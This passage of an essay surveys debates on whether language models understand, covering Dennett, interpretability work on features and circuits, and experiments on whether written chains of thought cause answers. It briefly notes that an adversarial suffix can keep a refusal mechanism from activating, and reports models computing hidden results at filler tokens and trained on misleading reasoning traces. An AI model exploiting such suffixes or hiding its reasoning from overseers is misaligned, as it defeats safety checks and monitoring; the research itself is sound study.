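In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell describes the models' abilities as jagged, meaning that they excel at some problems and fail at others that look similar. People who are good at one skill are often good at related ones. Someone who wins a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can also do a ten-year-old's math homework. Researchers at Apple tested models on problems of about a ten-year-old's level, with an irrelevant detail added to each. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on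 Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. All the models tested did substantially worse with such details than without them.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may well ignore the irrelevant detail about the small kiwis. But Mitchell's argument doesn't depend on any single failure. If a model can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people, there is good reason to doubt that GPT-4's bar exam score is evidence of its other skills.

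Both Mitchell and Kambhampati draw on a warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), he criticized researchers who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". A programmer who does this assumes what he ought to show, and may well fool himself. McDermott advised calling the part "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it performs some part of understanding. "Chain of thought" is this kind of name. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, treated the word "aha" in R1's output as a moment of insight, though they had observed only that the model produced the word.

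McDermott's advice applies to sceptics too. "Retrieval" is the name of a familiar process, so a researcher who uses the word has to show that the model does something like looking things up.

### What the models should get wrong

If models rely on retrieval, they should do worse when a problem keeps its logic but loses its familiar wording. Kambhampati's group tested this by renaming the actions and relations in a puzzle about stacking blocks. "Pick up" becomes "attack", and a block that sits on another now "craves" it. One solution reads "feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a", which means taking block d off c, putting it down, picking up c and placing it on a. The new names don't affect ordinary planning software, because the rules are the same, but GPT-4's results fell sharply.

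People would probably also find the renamed puzzle harder, so a modest drop in a model's performance would be weak evidence that it lacks understanding. But someone who understood the rules could still translate them back into the original terms, and a reasoning model has plenty of room to write out a translation.

If this view is right, models should also fail to carry out procedures they can describe when a task is much longer than the examples they learned from. A child who knows long multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length, given enough paper. Kambhampati thinks that models mostly don't learn the procedure and can follow its steps only up to a limit, which he calls the inference horizon. A 2025 paper from Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on harder versions of simple puzzles, and Kambhampati attributes the collapse to this limit. Sébastien Bubeck of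 OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the collapse came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem.

Failure on a long task does not necessarily show a lack of understanding, since occasional slips add up even for someone who knows the procedure perfectly. Easy but unfamiliar problems are a better test, because even a careless expert should solve them. Kambhampati and colleagues trained a transformer on complicated mazes and then gave it some with no walls between the start and the goal. It failed on these, and often kept writing until it reached its output limit. The model was trained only on mazes, so the result may not carry over to models with much broader training.

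## The view that competence does not need understanding

Kambhampati and Mitchell look for mistakes that would reveal a lack of understanding. Daniel Dennett, a Tufts University philosopher who wrote about minds and evolution, thought this lack often goes unnoticed because most skills in nature work well without understanding. He called this "competence without comprehension".

### Skill from parts that grasp nothing

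A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its foster parents' eggs out of the nest, which leaves more food for the cuckoo. In *Darwin’s “Strange Inversion of Reasoning”* (2009), Dennett points out that there is an excellent reason for this behaviour but that the chick doesn't need to know it. Nobody else had to know it either, because the routine spread through chicks that pushed out eggs surviving more often.

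Robert MacKenzie, an early critic of Darwin, was outraged by this idea. He complained in 1868 that Darwin had put ignorance in the place of wisdom, because Darwin's theory implied that for a living thing to arise, "it is not requisite to know how to make it." Dennett thinks MacKenzie summed up the theory exactly and was wrong only to reject it.

Dennett saw the same idea in the work of Alan Turing, who set out the principles of the modern computer in 1936. At the time a "computer" was a person, often a woman with a degree in mathematics, who did calculations for a living. In *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (2012), Dennett describes how Turing split this job into steps so small that none of them requires any knowledge of arithmetic. For example, a person might mistake a row of eleven nines for a row of ten, but a machine can compare their lengths by crossing off one digit from each row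 until one runs out. At each step it only has to detect whether another digit is there.

Someone who understood arithmetic still had to design the steps, so a critic can say that the machine's competence depends on its designer's understanding. Dennett answers that natural selection produced eyes and wings without a designer. Language models are more like eyes and wings than like Turing's machine, because people write the training program but not the procedures the model learns.

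In the Oxford talk *If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they?*, Dennett (2013) borrows an example about Breton fishing boats from the French philosopher Alain. Boat builders copy the boats that come back. The boats improve over time even if the builders' theories about hulls are wrong, because the bad designs are lost at sea. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works much the same way, since nobody has to know why an attempt passed the check.

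The talk also compares an Australian termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which looks remarkably similar. Gaudí had plans and a chain of people to carry out his orders, while the termites have neither and each simply reacts to what is around it. But Gaudí understood buildings, even though his brain was also a kind of colony, made up of billions of neurons that understand even less than termites do. Dennett concludes that understanding results from skill rather than producing it. He thinks people got from the termite kind of mind to Gaudí's largely through words and other tools that they pick up from their culture and can use before they understand them.

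If Dennett is right, this supports the systems reply to Searle's Chinese room. He called Searle and others who deny that computers could ever have minds "mind creationists". But Searle's doubts were about programs, not brains, and the termite example doesn't resolve them. It shows that mindless parts can make up a mind, but not that any parts that follow the right rules can.

### How much comprehension is none

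Dennett thought comprehension came in degrees, although the phrase "competence without comprehension" makes it sound either present or absent. He saw no principled line above which true comprehension begins. In the 2012 essay he says that a computer's processor "sorta" understands addition, because it reliably adds when a program instructs it to. A chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett says he sorta understands E = mc².

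Dennett had already applied this idea to machines in 2009. He wrote that people may insist on calling a machine's abilities competence without comprehension, but that as those abilities grow, the claim that it comprehends nothing sounds "less and less persuasive".

Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) can seem to take the opposite position. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, quotes its rule that nobody should credit an animal with comprehension if competence alone would explain what it does, and takes Dennett to conclude that genuine comprehension is uniquely human. Lindeman (2018), in a review of the book, puts more weight on Dennett's view that comprehension comes in degrees, and notes that he refuses on principle to say where it first appeared.

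Dennett's reply, *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), removes most of the conflict. He writes that comprehension is "partial and variable, even in our own species", and that researchers should begin by assuming that an animal lacks *human-level* comprehension. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who claim human-level comprehension, but an animal that lacks it may still have some lesser degree of comprehension.

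"Without understanding" then becomes a claim about how much understanding is missing. On Dennett's approach, we could say that the coding agent that repaired the online shop's delivery charges "sorta" understands the shop's delivery rules. Anyone who wants to say more has to specify what a programmer grasps about those rules that the agent doesn't, and which tasks would show the difference.

Dennett never worked out how this view applies to reasoning models. He told Tufts Now, in *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), that large language models were "largely unanticipated, certainly by me", and he died in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1. He had described earlier systems as clueless, but his view that understanding comes in degrees makes it hard to defend using his phrase to deny that today's models understand anything.

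### Absent, or beside the point

Some people who think competence is enough say that the models succeed without understanding. Others say that nobody needs to know whether the models understand. Evidence of understanding, such as proof that a model has an accurate inner model of a subject, would count against the first claim but not the second.

The mathematician Terence Tao also thinks current AI tools lack something, but he calls it intelligence rather than understanding. In a December 2025 post, eleven months before Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he doubted that these tools could reach genuine general intelligence but saw "artificial general cleverness" becoming real. He defined this as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, which might involve chance, brute force or tricks in the training data. Tao compared the result to a magic trick,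 which can become less impressive once people learn how it is done.

Tao added that cleverness works especially well when strict checks filter out bad attempts. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1 of every 200 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them include at least one correct proof is 99.3% (1 − 0.995^1000). A proof checker makes such a model very useful to a mathematician, who would otherwise have no quick way to find the roughly five correct proofs among the 1,000 attempts.

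This is close to Kambhampati's advice to pair models with verifiers, but Tao claims much less about what happens inside the model. Cleverness can include retrieval, brute-force search or something nobody has identified, so his description is hard to refute but also predicts little. It fits a 60,000-page proof that experts can't follow, but it would fit almost any other success too, because Tao doesn't name a problem that intelligence could solve and cleverness couldn't.

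Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, also hold that the models lack understanding in any demanding sense, but they say that the models reason. They define reasoning by what it achieves, as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, whereas philosophers have long treated it as a way of getting from one state of understanding to another. A model that imitates a person thinking aloud, tests what it has written and corrects itself can meet their definition. On this definition, understanding is "optional (although certainly useful)". People do something similar when they apply a rule of thumb without knowing the principle behind it.

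Searle objected to this kind of argument in 1980 by pointing out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. But a simulated addition of 2 and 3 does produce 5. Whether Kempt and Lavie are right depends on whether reasoning is more like addition or rain. For solving problems, it seems more like addition, because a solution is equally good however the model reached it. Kempt and Lavie accept that imitation has a drawback, arguing that the models' reasoning is brittle without common sense or contact with the world.

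The idea of setting the question aside goes back to Turing, who wrote in 1950 that the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", as quoted in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026). *Six misconceptions about large language models* recommends replacing "does it have a mind?" with a question about which tasks a model can reliably perform. OpenAI's Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that it is "more productive to talk about what they can do" than to explain the successes away. He also says in the same interview that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, so he isn't denying that the models understand.

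Mitchell, though a sceptic, gave a good example for this view in AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that it relies on very complex statistical associations, and that "we don't know what they are, but they seem to work." Biologists use its predictions without first settling whether it understands proteins. If a language model's proofs are correct, mathematicians could use them in the same way.

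AlphaFold, however, only predicts the shapes of proteins, and researchers could check its accuracy against the many thousands of shapes that laboratories had already measured by other methods. A language model, by contrast, will attempt almost any task a user gives it.

### Where the competence stops

Critics object to relying on AI models whose success nobody can explain, because past success alone doesn't show where the models will start to fail. Boat builders who copy whichever boats return to Brittany have the same problem. They don't know how their boats would do in Arctic ice, but if they knew why the hulls worked, they could at least make an informed guess.

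Dennett gives the example of a rat that falls ill after a meal and from then on avoids food with that smell. Learning this from one bad experience is impressive, but the rat is easy to trick because it depends so heavily on the smell. Dennett calls this "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model".

We can usually guess where a person's skill will fail, but the jagged abilities that Mitchell describes make this much harder with models. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious. They conclude that such a failure doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence.

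This makes Bubeck's question harder to answer than it sounds, since what a model can do includes cases that nobody has tested. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a single test can neither establish an ability nor rule it out. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs, for instance, because the wording confused her. Mitchell therefore wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust the systems. Some philosophers argue that such talk of trust reintroduces the notion of understanding. Tal Linzen, a researcher at NYU and Google, set a more modest requirement when he told Quanta Magazine that a system should apply a procedure reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning.

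People who think only outputs matter can reply that checking them removes the need to predict failures. Nobody had to work out where Claude was likely to go wrong in number theory, because Lean checked every line of the Riemann proof. Knowing why something works also doesn't always reveal its limits. Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. About a decade later, researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children, by comparing sick children with healthy ones, not by reasoning from Vane's discovery.

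The reply is convincing when someone can check each output before relying on it, but often people can check only a track record. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) considers a medical version of Watson, IBM's question-answering system. If it diagnosed illness better than doctors, he argues, doctors would have a moral duty to use it, and whether it thinks would be "beside the point". But no program can confirm a diagnosis the way Lean confirms a proof. The doctor would be relying on Watson's record with earlier patients, which is good evidence about a new patient only if that patient resembles them in the ways that affect Watson's diagnoses. To judge that, the doctor needs some idea of how Watson reaches its answers. Dennett himself warns in the same essay of "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

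A weak check can also be much worse than it looks. Suppose a human reviewer replaces the proof checker for those 1,000 attempts, accepts every correct proof and wrongly accepts 1% of the others. The reviewer will accept the five good proofs and about ten bad ones, so about two out of three accepted proofs will be wrong.

Some questions don't have even a weak check that everyone would accept. Suppose someone asks a model whether to move a parent with dementia into a care home against the parent's wishes. Thoughtful people disagree about such cases, and the outcome won't settle the matter because nobody can see how the other choice would have turned out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. Lean would accept a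 correct proof either way, but the person asking about the care home has only the model's reasons to go on, and needs to know whether the advice would change if the parent's situation were different.

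## The view that the models understand in a way of their own

Some researchers think that language models do understand, and that people overlook it because they expect understanding to look human. Some base this view on what the models can do, and others on what researchers have found inside the models.

### The argument from behaviour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in the journal Nature, argue that artificial general intelligence has already arrived. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, and wrote the essay after a year of discussions at the University of California San Diego. They conclude that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", a line quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

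They define general intelligence as strong performance in each of many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. The definition doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no person has either. Johnson, who describes the essay for the university, reports that it sets out three tiers of evidence. The lowest tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 the San Diego group placed the best models in the middle tier.

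The group answers most objections by comparing models with people. It likens the falsehoods that models state with confidence to people's false memories. It answers the objection that models have no bodies with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and whom nobody thought less intelligent for it.

This is the same kind of inference as inferring legal skill from a bar exam, but it draws on many more tests, so a single odd gap in a model's abilities weakens it less. Its conclusion is also only about intelligence, so someone who thinks that reasoning doesn't need understanding could accept the whole essay and still deny that the models understand anything.

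*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) makes a much stronger claim, the "Whole Hog Thesis", that models like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. Cappelen and Dever reject arguments that a model is "just" a token predictor, or "just" any other kind of computation. They also reply to what they call "Games of Lacks", in which a critic says that models lack something, such as a body or a connection between words and things, and concludes that models have no minds. They answer each time that models have it or that a mind doesn't need it, often because some people lack it too. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

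The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because a person who can't move still has senses, has had a childhood and has something to gain or lose. A mind might be able to lack any one of these, but not all of them at once.

Cappelen and Dever speculate that models may have "alien" contents, meaning thoughts that no human concept captures, but they mostly apply the ordinary human vocabulary unchanged. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes the book version of *Going Whole Hog*, which describes ChatGPT as an agent "on par with humans".

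### Features, connections and circuits

Leon Bergen, one of the San Diego group, told the university that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the internal workings of trained models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw on this research to argue that models understand some things in a sense that people can check. They start from an old philosophical idea, that to understand something is to see how it fits together, and look for three kinds of structure that could make this possible in a network.

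The simplest is a feature. At each layer, a model's activity is a long list of numbers, which researchers picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for something. To detect one, researchers can compute

score = w · x + b

where x is the list of numbers, w is the direction and b sets the threshold. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. A positive score means that the feature is present. Take a toy layer with two numbers, a direction of (0.8, 0.6) and a b of −2. Activity of (3, 1) scores 2.4 + 0.6 − 2 = 1, so the feature is present. Activity of (1, 1) scores −0.6, so it's absent.

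A layer of a model can hold more features than it has neurons, because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles. Because the angles are not exactly right angles, the features interfere with each other slightly. If two features lie 88 degrees apart, activating one also registers on the other at about 3.5% of its strength (the cosine of 88 degrees). The interference does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once.

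Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The feature responded to the bridge's name in many languages, to indirect descriptions and to photographs, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

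That intervention matters because, as Millière and Buckner point out, detecting information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. To show that, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes too. Beckmann and Queloz treat a feature that passes such tests as a basic form of understanding, which they call conceptual, because the feature connects many different descriptions of the same thing.

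Connections between features store facts. In a simplified example, activity in the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge raises the activity of features for San Francisco, 1937 and the designer Joseph Strauss. Some models also track facts that change. One model, which learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves, tracks whose disc is on each square.

A circuit carries out a procedure. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and later repeats "Michael". One part of the model has marked the earlier "Jordan" as following "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, another part finds the marked word and makes "Jordan" more likely as the next word. The circuit also works on strings of random tokens, so it can't be a stored fact about Michael Jordan.

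Beckmann and Queloz consider this circuit only a step towards their highest form of understanding, which requires a principle that unifies many facts. Their main example is a small network that replaced a memorized table of sums with a general method of addition. They call such understanding "crystallized" because it is fixed once training ends. They treat "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new principle during a task, as a separate question.

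### Depth and hold

A model usually uses several mechanisms in parallel, some of them crude shortcuts and others excellent. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the probability of every sport, while the name separately raises the probability of basketball and lowers that of the other sports.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare a model to a jury with a new panel every day. The panels are the model's layers, and the notes they leave for later panels are its features. Each panel reads the earlier notes and adds its own. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody presides, but the jury has to return one verdict on the last day.

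We normally think of understanding as one thing behind several abilities, so that a person who can explain a rule can usually follow it. A model can explain a rule and still fail to follow it. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme, but then completed a poem whose first line ended in "out" with a third line ending in "soft". When researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said no. The researchers called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the model's understanding is not merely a façade, since it could both explain the rule and spot the mistake.

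They propose a definition to fit such systems. A model understands a case when the case correctly recruits what they call sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the output. Circuitry is sound if its structure matches the subject closely enough that using it would reliably give correct answers. It can be a combination of mechanisms, none of which would be enough alone, and a model can have several such combinations for one task. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, twenty searches for the circuit behind a task found several circuits that barely overlapped, each sufficient for the task.

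A wrong answer can then have several causes. The model may lack the relevant circuitry, or the circuitry may be present but inactive, as when a strange suffix on a dangerous request keeps a model's refusal mechanism from switching on. The model may also apply the circuitry badly. Queloz and Beckmann, with a colleague, report that the Manhattan route model contains an accurate map after all but mislocates the taxi on it. Finally, other mechanisms may outweigh the circuitry. Some models have a circuit that judges the logical form of an argument correctly, but they still tend to reject a valid argument with the conclusion that some apples are institutions, because mechanisms that respond to plausibility have a stronger effect on the answer.

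A model can also reach correct answers through faulty internal mechanisms. Researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it did so reliably. But it relied partly on the actors' names, and swapping one name for another often reversed the classification.

Queloz and Beckmann use "depth" for how accurate and general a model's circuitry is, and "hold" for how reliably the right circuitry is activated and controls the output. Imagine two models that work out the day of the week for any date. The first always uses the same method, which wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, so it gets dates before March 1900 wrong. Its understanding is shallow but has a firm hold, and it needs to learn a better rule. The second contains the full calendar rule, but for famous dates a partly memorized association sometimes overrides it. Its understanding is deep but has a weak hold,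 and it needs better coordination of what it already has. Both might score 90%, so a developer couldn't tell from the score alone which problem to fix.

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. Queloz and Beckmann take it as proof of what is possible, and argue that larger models should be at least as able to form general procedures. But nobody can fully reverse-engineer the leading models, so for these they rely partly on behaviour, such as whether answers stay the same when the wording changes, though they say behaviour can't reliably distinguish depth from hold.

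### The argument from trust

Queloz and Beckmann argue against the view that this talk of understanding is unnecessary, using what they call the reintroduction argument. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient and gets an intriguing diagnosis.

1. The doctor has to decide how far to trust this diagnosis for this patient.
2. A mathematical description of the model doesn't help, because it is equally true of good diagnoses and ludicrous ones. Calling the model a pattern matcher doesn't help either, unless she can say which kind of pattern matching deserves trust.
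3. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark leaves the question open, because the model may have earned it with shortcuts. She could look only at similar past cases, but which cases are similar depends on what is causing the illness, and that is what she asked the model.
4. She therefore has to ask about whatever persists inside the model from case to case. Would the diagnosis change if the causes changed? Does it hold up in unfamiliar cases? Does it fit with what the model says about complications and treatment? Has the model condensed its cases into an underlying rule?
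5. Philosophers have proposed each of these as the mark of understanding.
6. So the doctor is using the concept of understanding, or a close descendant of it, whatever she calls it.

A critic can dispute step 3. Suppose a hospital has recorded the model's diagnoses for 1,000 patients who had puzzled its doctors, and 900 of the diagnoses turned out to be right. The doctor then has a decent, though not conclusive, reason to trust the next diagnosis without knowing anything about circuits. She relies on colleagues in much the same way. As with Watson, the record is weaker evidence about a patient who is unlike the earlier ones.

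Step 6 is easier to attack. Meteorologists ask all of these questions about a weather simulation. They check whether its forecast changes correctly when the sea is warmer, whether it still works in unusual conditions, whether its wind and rain predictions agree, and whether it rests on the laws of physics. Few of them would say that the simulation understands the weather. Queloz and Beckmann reply to this kind of objection that the debate about AI understanding is about such questions. Searle would disagree. He wanted to know whether the symbols mean anything to the machine, and the doctor can get good answers to all her questions without finding that out. The argument gives her a strong reason to care about what happens inside the model, but not to call it understanding.

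### Map users and mapmakers

Even if a model's circuitry is sound, it may not justify everything the word "understanding" suggests. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) accepts nearly all of Beckmann and Queloz's claims: that models have meaningful inner representations, that these affect the output, and that models draw real inferences from them. Wu disagrees about what follows from these claims.

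Suppose two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes the mapmaker never thought of. Both then receive reports about a different set of passages between six places, covering all 15 possible connections. One system draws a new map from the reports, but the other can't replace its old one. No question about the old map could have revealed this difference, because both systems would have given the same answer.

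Following instructions is also different from discovery. A system might perfectly apply a new rule that is fully described to it, yet be unable to work out the same rule from examples that contain all the necessary information. A model that learns a card game from its rulebook has learned something, but this doesn't show that it could have learned the game by watching people play.

When Wu applies this to Beckmann and Queloz's examples, most of their claims still hold. The bridge feature is evidence that Claude can recognize the bridge, and the addition circuit is evidence that the network can do sums it never saw in training. Neither is evidence that the trained model could discover a new rule. The network discovered its method of addition together with a training program that adjusted its weights, and the finished model doesn't include that program. Beckmann and Queloz's distinction between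 crystallized and fluid understanding already allows for this.

The objection weakens the argument from trust more. Suppose a model has sound circuitry for every known lung disease, and the first hundred patients with a new virus arrive at a hospital. The doctors need to know whether the model can form an accurate picture of the new disease from those patients' records, and they can't infer this from its mastery of the old diseases. Wu accepts that they might be able to infer it from other evidence, such as repeated success at finding rules from examples.

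### Whether the definition is too easy to satisfy

Beckmann and Queloz say that their single-layer network, which can only add, meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding. By the later definition, a pocket calculator seems to do even better. It would have a deep understanding of addition, with a nearly perfect hold on its output, because its internal states correspond to numbers, its steps follow the rules of arithmetic, it uses these states and steps in every sum, and nothing competes with them for control of the display.

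Reserving the term "understanding" for systems that learned their circuitry would exclude calculators, but it would also exclude an exact copy of the addition network that an engineer had wired by hand, even though the original would count. Dennett would probably have accepted that a calculator understands addition, since he said that a computer's processor "sorta" does. Queloz and Beckmann could accept it too, because they want a concept that separates trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones, and a calculator's outputs are trustworthy.

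The calculator seems to lack everything else that people who understand addition can do, such as explaining it, finding the mistake in a child's homework and saying what would change if we counted in eights. If understanding required all these abilities together, it would exclude the calculator and also many language models. Queloz and Beckmann drop this requirement because they think it reflects how human minds happen to be organized.

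In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give a general defence of such arguments. They accuse researchers of holding models to human standards without showing that those standards are relevant. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model can't be really competent if its method differs from ours. They argue that a model that learns a general way of adding is competent at addition even if no school teaches that method, whereas a model that only looks up memorized sums is not. They consider human abilities a sensible place to start, but don't think competence should be defined by them.

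A related mistake, "auxiliary oversight", is to treat every failure as proof that an ability is missing. Researchers reported that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

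This defence is easy to overuse, because almost any failure can be excused. Mitchell and a colleague found that models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Other researchers replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. But people also have to count to solve the scrambled puzzles. Such an excuse is convincing when someone removes the obstacle and the model then succeeds, as happened in Lampinen's work.

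The charge of bias also does not settle the case of the calculator. Millière and Rathkopf give good reasons not to count a model's strange method against it, but they are defending the models' competence, which Dennett's followers never doubted. Someone who thinks that understanding is more than competence can accept all of these reasons.

They also warn of the opposite bias. Researchers can pick out a feature or circuit that contributes little to what a large network does and give it a human name, much as McDermott's programmers labelled parts of their code "UNDERSTAND".

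## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A chain of thought looks like an easier way to find out how a model works than its features and circuits, because anyone can read it. If a model writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then answers that 17 × 24 is 408, most readers assume that it added 340 and 68. That assumption combines three claims:

- **Accuracy:** models get more answers right when they write intermediate text.
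- **Meaning:** the text means what it seems to mean, so "340" plays the same part in the model's calculation as it would in a person's.
- **Causation:** the content of the text produces the answer, so changing 340 to 350 would change the answer to 418.

Nobody in this debate disputes the claim about accuracy, but it could be true even if the other two claims are false. A model that had memorized 408 might write correct steps that have no effect on its answer. Another might use "340" as a code for something else, so that the text caused the answer but didn't mean what it seems to. Or the text might improve accuracy only because extra tokens add computation, whatever the words are.

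### Dots instead of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested the last possibility by replacing the words with dots. They trained a small transformer with 34 million parameters to search a list of codes for three that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 251, 317 and 542 qualify because 2 + 3 + 5, 5 + 1 + 4 and 1 + 7 + 2 all equal 10. On lists of 12 three-digit codes, models that had to answer immediately were right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing on this test. With a row of dots between the list and the answer, accuracy was 100%.

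Dots can help because a transformer computes something at every position in its input. At each dot it can add up a different pair of codes, and in the next layer it can look for a third code that completes the triple. A list of 12 codes contains 66 pairs, so the extra positions are useful.

But dots can't replace every chain of thought. A written word gives the next pass through the layers a result to build on, while a dot is the same whatever the model has computed. Dots therefore let a model do more work in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. This fits He and colleagues' version of the die puzzle, where filler could not replace the running results.

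The 2024 models also needed training in which half the examples had the sums of the pairs written out. Models trained only on dots did not benefit from them, and neither did the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5.

Some much larger models can use filler without this training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion). On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. It also raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, from 31% to 46% when the researchers suppressed its usual chain of thought. Counting or reciting the alphabet generally worked about as well as dots.

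The researchers could also see some of what the models computed at the dots. One type of question required adding two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 and 6). The researchers could often read both numbers, and then their sum, from the model's internal activity at the dots. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing. In another test, they copied the activity at the dots from one question into another. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second question, so the hidden results affected the output.

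These experiments show that text can improve answers without meaning anything to a reader, but not that ordinary chains of thought are equally empty. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working on the equations, Brauer and colleagues found each intermediate value in its activity just before the model wrote it down. For these equations, at least, the written numbers matched what the model was computing. When it wrote dots instead, the values were spread across the positions in a different pattern.

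### Directions for the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Kambhampati's group, describes training models to write text about the wrong problem, which, unlike a row of dots, can mislead a reader. The models were small, with about 380 million parameters, and learned from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. One model trained on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct path and a record of how a standard search program had found it. A second trained on the same mazes and paths, but each was paired with the search record from another maze. A third trained on only the mazes and paths.

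| Text before the path in training | Correct paths, familiar type of maze | Correct paths, unfamiliar cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Search record for the same maze | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Search record for a different maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The swapped records described a different maze, so they can't have helped by describing the one being solved. Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of both models on familiar mazes, to 89.6% with correct records and 99.5% with swapped ones. In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped only some of the records. Accuracy fell with a mixture and recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. The researchers think this suggests that consistent text matters more than correct text.

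Models that had learned from correct records sometimes wrote an invalid record and still found a correct path. This was rare on familiar mazes, where 97.7% of correct paths followed a valid record. In a separate test on problems that needed longer records than any in training, the figure was 52%.

The experiment is good evidence that text can help without being about the problem, but weaker evidence about whether a model that learned from correct records uses them. If one person does mental arithmetic by picturing an abacus and another does it just as well by some other method, the second person's success doesn't show whether the first relies on the abacus. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from training Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, on the mazes, but that is still a small model trained on a single task.

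### Changing one step at a time

Researchers can test causation more directly by changing part of a model's own chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, did this with eleven open models, including several from 2026 in a revised version of the paper. They slightly altered the numbers in one step, asked for an answer straight away, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is

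score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they are not. The score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The step has little effect when the rest of the chain is correct, but it can make the answer much more likely when the rest is wrong.

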